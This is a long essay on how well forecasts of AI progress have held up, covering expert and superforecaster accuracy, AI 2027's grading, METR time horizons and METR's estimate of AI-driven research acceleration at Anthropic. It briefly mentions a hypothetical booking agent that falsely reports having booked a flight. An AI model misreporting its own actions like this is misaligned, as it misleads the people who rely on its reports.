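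The AI experts' score is weaker evidence that they knew something the superforecasters didn't, because climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about their own subject, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If a field attracts optimists, as AGI research may, its experts will seem knowledgeable whenever progress speeds up. Two climate questions can't establish that this explains the AI experts' score, but they make it hard to attribute the score entirely to expertise.

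Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so its accuracy presumably came from other questions.

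#### Short-range scores and distant forecasts

The institute had hoped to use these scores to find out whose views about the distant future deserve more weight. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of the long-term risks, so we can't use accuracy on benchmarks to decide whose distant forecasts to trust.

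Epoch AI reports that, in a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

Even a strong correlation in the tournament would have shown only what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100. To learn whether they are right, we also need scores on distant questions, which don't exist yet. When the next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, it will show whether skill over two or three years carries over to eight, but a forecast of general AI by 2050 covers a much longer period.

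### Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited the 421 respondents to the 2025 survey mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. One would expect such a group to be more likely than most to be too optimistic about the coming year.

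LEAP's experts are more eminent. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and 339 took part. The table compares median forecasts from both groups with what happened. It also includes one forecast by superforecasters that Todd reports. FrontierMath tests AI on very hard mathematics problems, Cybench on hacking challenges, SWE-bench Verified on real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench Pro on competitive programming problems.

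| Forecast | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, 2030 (Murphy and colleagues) | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2030 (LEAP experts) | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
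| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters, in Todd) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The young enthusiasts forecast benchmark scores well, though they were too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. The eminent panel expected progress to come years later than it did. Its median expert expected LiveCodeBench Pro scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges.

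Even the enthusiasts underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many said they had assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

The respondents were less accurate about risk. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own official risk rating for its models in several categories. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology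 as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6% did.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and has scored his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that a year early. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro for the same date was 23%, which was well above the panel's average but less than half of what AI had achieved by the end of 2025. For AI's share of work tasks, METR's time horizon and company revenue, he thinks the results will fall within his ranges, though his median for revenue may prove too high. Todd had argued in public for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the conclusion that others were too cautious suits him, but the benchmark scores do support it.

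He blames two mistakes. First, progress had sped up during 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misread the early scores. If ability on a test grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a barely visible gain at the start can precede a very large one.

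By spring 2026, AI had progressed faster than many of the LEAP panel's forecasts, and the panel was still underestimating its pace. METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, doubled from 1.5 hours while the survey was open and almost reached the panel's forecast for the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters, who had been more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, now expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

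### *AI 2027*, as its authors marked it

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. It describes month by month how AI might develop from mid-2025, and includes numerical predictions readers can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on those measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on schedule.

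OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The gap had widened by September 2026, for which Todd puts Anthropic's yearly rate at around $65 billion, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored only 74.5%.

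The overall percentage varies a good deal with how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions into categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they preferred the lower, less flattering figures.

One result also depends on which version of the forecast is scored. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on the graph that the group published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the underlying model, it was growing at 104% of the forecast pace. The published graph is the fairer standard for scoring a public forecast because it was all readers had, but the corrected path is more useful for judging the model itself.

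Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected to the weighting. In the scenario, everything dramatic that happens in 2027 results from AI speeding up AI research, an effect the group calls uplift. The group estimated that uplift had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace, but counted it as one category among several. If the other categories averaged 70%, giving uplift half the weight would lower the total to about 44%.

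Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was harsh, because the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start, and uplift had risen from that lower level at about the rate they expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure is an educated guess. The newsletter's author accepted the clarifications and corrected the post. The clarifications explain the 17%, but a wrong starting point is still a forecasting error, and the rest of the scenario depends more on uplift than on any other quantity.

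A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden leap after that, so a 75% score for the first part is weak evidence about the second. Progress could also fall behind the scenario without falling behind its authors' median forecasts, which were later.

### What the heads of the laboratories said

Company leaders rarely give probabilities, and their claims are often worded too loosely to be proved wrong. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems "that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (Fortune, 2025), which no event could show to be false. The same article quotes Amodei as saying that AI at or above the human level "could come as early as 2026", which can't be proved wrong either. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a firmer claim he made at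 Davos that January, that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. That forecast will be wrong if no such system exists by the end of 2027.

The next table covers the claims that are clearest or nearest to their deadlines. Most come from the yearly collection that jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, keeps and scores.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result |
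|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Altman | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of very small discoveries | End of 2026 | Came true, and AI went well beyond it |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians, "likely" within a year | 2026 | About right |
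| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |

Amodei's claim about code didn't define how to count the code, and that can affect how the claim is scored. Some of jessicata's readers thought he might have meant the number of lines. She marked the claim false "in the relevant sense", because a line count means little when a short script can generate thousands of lines. She preferred to count the code that large technology companies put to use, and expected that the share was below 90% there too. Marking the prediction as missed by September 2025 doesn't show whether it was off by a year or by decades, which are different sorts of error.

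AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's claim about agents as a miss. *AI 2027* made nearly the same claim, predicting that AI systems would "function more like employees" in 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo marked that passage fairly accurate, citing the rapid spread of Anthropic's coding agent. The judges who gave these opposite marks had different ideas of what an employee does.

OpenAI's 2025 forecast was too cautious. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but in September 2026 it published its own model's solution to a Millennium problem. Schmidt, a former head of Google, came closer. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and says that Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

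Musk's second claim, which expires on 31 December 2026, was that superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". His earlier deadline also passed without the predicted event, so a second miss would begin to suggest a damaging pattern of predicting with near certainty and then extending the date.

Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who heard "in six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. In the same proportion, a one-year forecast becomes one to three years, so Musk's 2024 claim could come true as late as 2027 and still fit the pattern. That is generous, but most panel experts' forecasts would have to be shortened by a much larger factor to match what happened in mathematics.

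AI Forecast Ledger shows a worse record, with only one of its five settled forecasts marked as a hit. Most of the 2025 predictions that jessicata evaluated were also too optimistic. However, both collections draw on claims that attracted attention, and she notes that people who make notable predictions about the next year tend to expect impressive results. Expert surveys also include the majority who don't make such predictions. The average expert can therefore underestimate the speed of progress even when the best-known predictions overestimate it.

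An example from her list also shows that a yes-or-no score doesn't measure how close a forecast's timing was. Someone writing as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. A researcher whose median date was 2054, and who therefore gave 2025 about a 2% chance, would have scored almost perfectly on the same question. But OpenAI published a model's solution to one of the problems less than nine months into 2026, which makes McLau's forecast look much better than the researcher's.

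### A habit of underestimating, or one surprise?

Readers should move every expert's date earlier if forecasters always underestimate AI, but that correction may already be out of date if the forecasters all missed the same event.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress repeatedly, which suggests a habit. Researchers did so in 2022 and 2024, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and LEAP's panelists in 2025 and again in spring 2026, despite plenty of warning. Alexander's account of researchers who choose dates a comfortable distance away would explain this, since such forecasts will always be too late when a field speeds up. The tests may also contribute. Researchers build benchmarks from problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero, where they can exceed a forecast by far more than they can fall short of it.

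But one or two causes could explain most of these errors. Language models improved unexpectedly fast after 2022, and the pace rose again in 2024. Anyone who extended an older trend would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so the three errors together are little more evidence than one would be. Todd says he corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, which is what one would expect if the errors came from a particular trend rather than a lasting tendency to forecast too low.

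Some records show no consistent tendency to predict progress too fast or too slow. The 2016 survey looked balanced for years, the AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, and forecasts on the Metaculus questions discussed earlier were evenly split between too fast and too slow. Some of the experts consulted in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) doubt that AI forecasting has any special problem.

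Forecasters have clearly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at well-defined problems, especially in mathematics, and their repeated misses in 2026 suggest that the cause is more than one unlucky year. This is some reason to distrust a late date for the next benchmark, but much less reason to bring forward the date for AI that can do every job, because forecasters have erred this consistently only on tests of ability.

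Forecasts of AI's wider effects have done better when they predicted little change. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. So far there have been no large effects on GDP or employment. This counts in favour of the forecasters' judgment, but it doesn't show whose timeline for general AI is right, because people who expect it in 2027 also expected normal economic figures in 2025 and 2026. It was also an easy forecast, because the economy usually changes little in eighteen months.

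### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so they might be able to avoid these errors. The main comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which AI systems answer questions about future events. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of them were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models.

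The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do today. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions settled so far tend to be short-range and rich in data, which suits machines. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's figures are out of date, however. It reported that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate on questions taken from prediction markets, but by July Cassi's system ranked above them on such questions.

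People and machines also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which poses about fifty questions a season on subjects such as elections and wars. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, and he works with one of the companies that build them.

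Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and good human forecasters are already near that limit. They would expect a tie. If AI becomes much more accurate than trained people over the next year or two, they will have been wrong about a skill they chose themselves.

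AI forecasters have been no better than human ones at predicting AI progress. Alexander says that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI every year. This summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, months before OpenAI published a solution to one. A forecaster who had said 50% would have given the actual outcome ten times the probability they did.

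Human and AI forecasters may well fail for the same reason. Good forecasters of both kinds start from how often similar things have happened before, which works for elections and coups. This method gives a low probability that an AI will solve a Millennium problem, because none had ever done so, and an AI that learned the method from people will apply it in the same way. When both forecasts are 5%, the second therefore adds very little to the first.

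## Choosing evidence that arrives before the deadline

Forecasters can test their views before general AI arrives, or before a forecast deadline passes without it, by using some earlier events as indicators. An early indicator helps to settle a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

Suppose the indicator is whether an AI system will score above 95% on a well-known programming test by the end of 2027, and the short-timeline and long-timeline camps both put the chance at 90%. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whether it happens (90 to 90) or not (10 to 10), so such a score would not be evidence for short timelines over long ones. Even if the long-timeline camp had said 85%, success would favour the short-timeline camp by only 1.06 to 1.

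Suppose the indicator is that by the end of 2027 an AI company will let AI systems choose and run all its experiments for three months without its research slowing down. The short-timeline camp gives this a 60% chance and the long-timeline camp 10%. If it happens, the ratio is 6 to 1, and a neutral reader should become 86% confident in the short-timeline view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 2.25 to 1 the other way, and the reader should become 69% confident in the long-timeline view. In general, a neutral reader should expect to move by half the difference between the two camps' probabilities, which is 25 percentage points here and zero for the programming test.

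The camps must also agree on what a result would mean, because otherwise the losing side can explain it away. After those three months, a sceptic might say that managers still decided which results mattered, so the AI wasn't really doing the research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a remedy in a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They gave experts and superforecasters hypothetical results of AI evaluations and asked what they would forecast if those results came in. Someone who has answered such a question will find it harder to dismiss the real result.

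Greenblatt did something similar for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's post, he proposed calling the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things, including nearly all of AI research and development. He said outsiders might need longer to judge the prediction if companies keep their best systems private.

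### Two days of looking for a disagreement

In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop that brought together proponents of the two best-known views of AI's future. The attendees included Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, Narayanan's co-author Kapoor, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who organised the joint effort. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

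Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their long-run views still differed greatly. The *AI 2027* side thought it more likely than not that companies would automate AI research and achieve superintelligence within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

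Both sides could agree about the near future because they expected AI to behave like an ordinary technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, and faster and more cheaply. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. If a theory predicts ordinary years followed by a sudden change, the ordinary years can't do much to confirm or refute it.

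The workshop failed, but there may still have been useful questions to ask. Its participants wanted *strongly held* disagreements, which an indicator doesn't need. If one side gives an event a 40% chance and the other gives it 5%, both agree that it probably won't happen, but its occurrence would favour the first side by 8 to 1. The joint essay gives no probabilities for its shared predictions, so readers can't see any such differences.

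### The joint predictions a year later

| Joint prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly on all those in three leading companies' 2025 reports | "Next few years"; 2027 or 2028 for the full list | On course |
| AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Open |
| Strong AGI probably hasn't arrived, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Open, but some signatories have changed their minds |
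| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics, on a plain reading |
| Automating part of AI research doesn't speed it up dramatically | Until strong AGI | In doubt |
| AI is at least as big a deal as the internet | None | Too vague to mark |

The benchmark prediction is bolder than it looks, because a single system would have to pass all the tests without special tuning for each. The list included tests of software repair and machine-learning research, and the signatories thought AI might saturate even puzzles designed to measure progress toward AGI. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. But the signatories said only that saturating the full list was "possible", so they wouldn't be wrong if it didn't happen.

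The prediction about chores has the same weakness. None of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They had in mind a system that usually works but occasionally gets lost in the website and then falsely reports that it booked the flight. A flawless booking agent in 2027 would not contradict their prediction either.

They did make a prediction about scientific discovery, and it failed in mathematics more than two years before the deadline. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was followed in November by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits to Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. A defender could say that mathematics isn't science, or that a proof with a human co-author isn't independent, but the essay contains neither qualification. Because both sides made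 this prediction, its failure is weak evidence about which to believe. It would be much stronger evidence if Kokotajlo had privately given such discoveries a 30% chance and Kapoor 5%.

The agreement about strong AGI seems to have broken down, now that the AI Futures Project's forecasters give a similar milestone a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone near the top of that range can no longer say that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.

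The signatories ended by saying that they were working together on metrics to distinguish their two futures in advance. A reader who commented on the essay asked for such metrics, and asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60 to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still supplied the ideas. Narayanan in effect answered for his side in September 2026. He expects that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify.

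Narayanan and Kapoor also announced in AI as Normal Technology that they would turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They complained that people disagree even about present facts, such as how fast AI is spreading, and that better predictions are of little use until someone can measure whether they came true. A year later, the two sides were still arguing from different measurements.

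### Whether a test measures the ability

Narayanan and Kapoor can expect AI to beat every benchmark and still expect slow change because they think the benchmarks have poor construct validity. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the extent to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A written driving exam, for example, is a good test of whether someone knows the rules but a poor test of whether they can drive. Similarly, SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix reported software bugs, but a software engineer also has to find out what the customer wants and decide whether a bug is worth fixing.

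For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Their recommendations include defining the ability being tested, choosing tasks that represent it, preparing for the possibility that models saw the questions in training, and analysing the errors. If a benchmark neglects any of these, scores can rise without much gain in the ability. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on the subject, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

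Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree that high scores overstate usefulness, but they think the gap is smaller. They treat some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Benchmarks are also cheap to run, repeatable and quick to give results, so they're good for measuring the pace of progress, which most forecasters have recently underestimated. But since both sides expect existing benchmarks to saturate, another record score would do little to show which side is right, as with any event that everyone gives a 90% chance.

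#### The METR time horizon

METR's time horizon is meant to put test results on a scale that means something outside the test. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

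The trend is appealing as evidence because it is fairly regular. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws. The error bars grow as the tasks get longer, but Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that this matters less than the slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between a 12-hour horizon and a 16-hour one is less than two months of progress.

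The trend doesn't show how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In April Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. He may have been right, but the two sides need to make this kind of judgment before the results come in. By August Lifland and colleagues were writing that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

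*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, observes that the time horizon was doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year. It argues that at least one of three things must be true: the pace will soon slow, AI will saturate the tests without becoming AGI, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Continued doubling at this pace would count against the first possibility, but it wouldn't help decide between the other two, which is where the camps disagree. The tasks are also in coding, an area AI companies concentrate on.

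Data from inside those companies could separate them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with the lengths of real work tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the tests by only about 20 months, which would do little to weaken the case for short timelines. But Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. A widening gap would mean that the trend itself is a bad guide to real work, though four months is a short period to support that conclusion.

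### Jobs, revenue and national statistics

Paid freelance jobs avoid some of the problems with benchmarks because nobody designed them as tests and they can be judged by a commercial standard. An evaluator can give an AI system a job that a client once paid a person to do, and ask whether a reasonable client would accept the result. If AI passed 95% of these jobs, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's view that present systems are unreliable. It would be much weaker evidence against Narayanan, who expects people to hand over to AI anything they can specify as a task. Freelance jobs already meet that condition, because a client has to specify a job to send it to a stranger.

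In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd favours revenue because it is the hardest measure to game, since companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful. Revenue also reflects the messy parts of real work. But it rises both when AI improves and when more firms adopt existing AI, and people who compare AI to electricity or the internet also expect AI to earn a great deal. To use revenue as a test, the camps would have to agree on a figure that AI could not plausibly earn as a mere tool.

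Productivity, employment and GDP are closest to what most people care about, and no AI company can tune a model to improve them. But they are poor early indicators because both camps predict unremarkable figures until strong AGI exists. If the short-timeline camp is right, these figures will become informative at about the same time as all the other evidence.

A more direct measure for the short-timeline theory is how much AI speeds up the people who build AI. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at AI companies twice as fast, a speedup factor of 2. He also estimated that the amount by which this factor exceeds 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the factor in August was really 1.04, which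 he treats as roughly the lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

That uncertainty is hard to reduce. METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 18% less time with late-2025 AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the experiment. Asking developers how much faster they work is easier, but METR warns that their estimates can be quite unreliable, and in an earlier METR study AI made tasks take 19% longer. When Anthropic used a staff survey for part of a risk report, METR (2026) responded that the results provided little evidence, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions.

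### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in November because of an indicator of this kind. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's new report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given this a probability of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half.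 METR estimated a speed-up of around two for well-specified tasks and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Taking 80% of the excess over the old pace gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Both inputs are uncertain. The 95% interval for the measured factor runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks. With 1.4, the factor due to AI is about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year.

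This uncertainty makes the evidence weaker than the 4% suggests. Suppose a rival model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up a 20% chance. If we were certain the speed-up was real, it would favour the rival by at least 5 to 1. But suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Then the rival would have given the report a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%, and the AI Futures Project's model would have given it about 13%. The ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. The rival model and the error rates are invented, but any realistic allowance for error has a similar effect, because a report of an event that was thought very improbable could easily be a false alarm.

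The group had been changing its mind about this quantity. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because it expected smaller speed-ups before that point. In February 2026 it judged the speed-up to be the part of *AI 2027* furthest behind schedule. By November the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI research changed remarkably fast or nobody can measure the speed-up well, and both are probably partly true.

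To get new dates, the group kept only those of its model's simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth, made the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, and all the forecasters considered 2027 likely. The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures met the November condition, and if the model was wrong about why progress speeds up, selecting among its simulations would not correct that. The group said it had reached no strong conclusion about the cause of the error.

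#### What the public couldn't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

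Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the analysis of what might hold progress back is missing too. He concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and they have some reason to, because METR's staff had not expected much acceleration before they looked.

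Cotra's arithmetic offers a partial check. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, the labour must speed up ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because easy ideas run out faster. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

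Those figures are consistent, but the factor of twelve is a self-report of the kind METR had criticised in May. METR's trials of late-2025 AI found speed-ups of roughly 1.04 to 1.2 among open-source developers. Anthropic's staff have much newer models and far more computing power, so the results don't contradict each other, but a rise from 1.2 to ten in about a year would be extraordinary. By the same arithmetic, a twofold speed-up of labour would speed up progress only 1.2-fold.

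#### A long-timeline reader's answer

A sceptic can accept METR's measurement but dispute what it means. The index combines benchmarks, so doubts about construct validity apply to it too. Progress has also sped up before for reasons that may not recur. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration.

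In September, before the report appeared, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion. He said companies must also automate whole processes, this must produce faster progress, and that progress must then speed up further progress. As a precedent, he cited software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. He added that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could worsen the slowdown by giving everyone similar ideas.

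METR's estimate weakens the part of this argument that distinguishes automating tasks from speeding up progress, because METR measured the pace of progress, at least on benchmarks. It also casts some doubt on the joint prediction that partial automation would not speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as a doubling of the fastest earlier sustained pace, plausibly caused by AI. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach that point, and Cotra thinks it already has. Narayanan's remaining objection is that limits outside the AI systems will stop faster research from leading to superintelligence, and a speed-up inside one company can't refute that.

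The next useful indicator is whether the pace keeps rising. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, while people who expect bottlenecks should expect the pace to level off. Both sides could state now how likely METR is to find a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic in autumn 2027, and what they would conclude if it did. Anthropic would also need to let outsiders see more of the evidence.

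## Why both camps can keep their views after the same evidence

Two theorems give strict conditions under which well-informed people can't stay decades apart in their forecasts for long, but the dispute about general AI doesn't meet those conditions. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior, and whose current opinions are common knowledge between them, must hold the same opinion. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved in 1962 that two people who keep seeing the same data will eventually make the same predictions, as long as neither rules out anything the other allows.

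### What the theorems require

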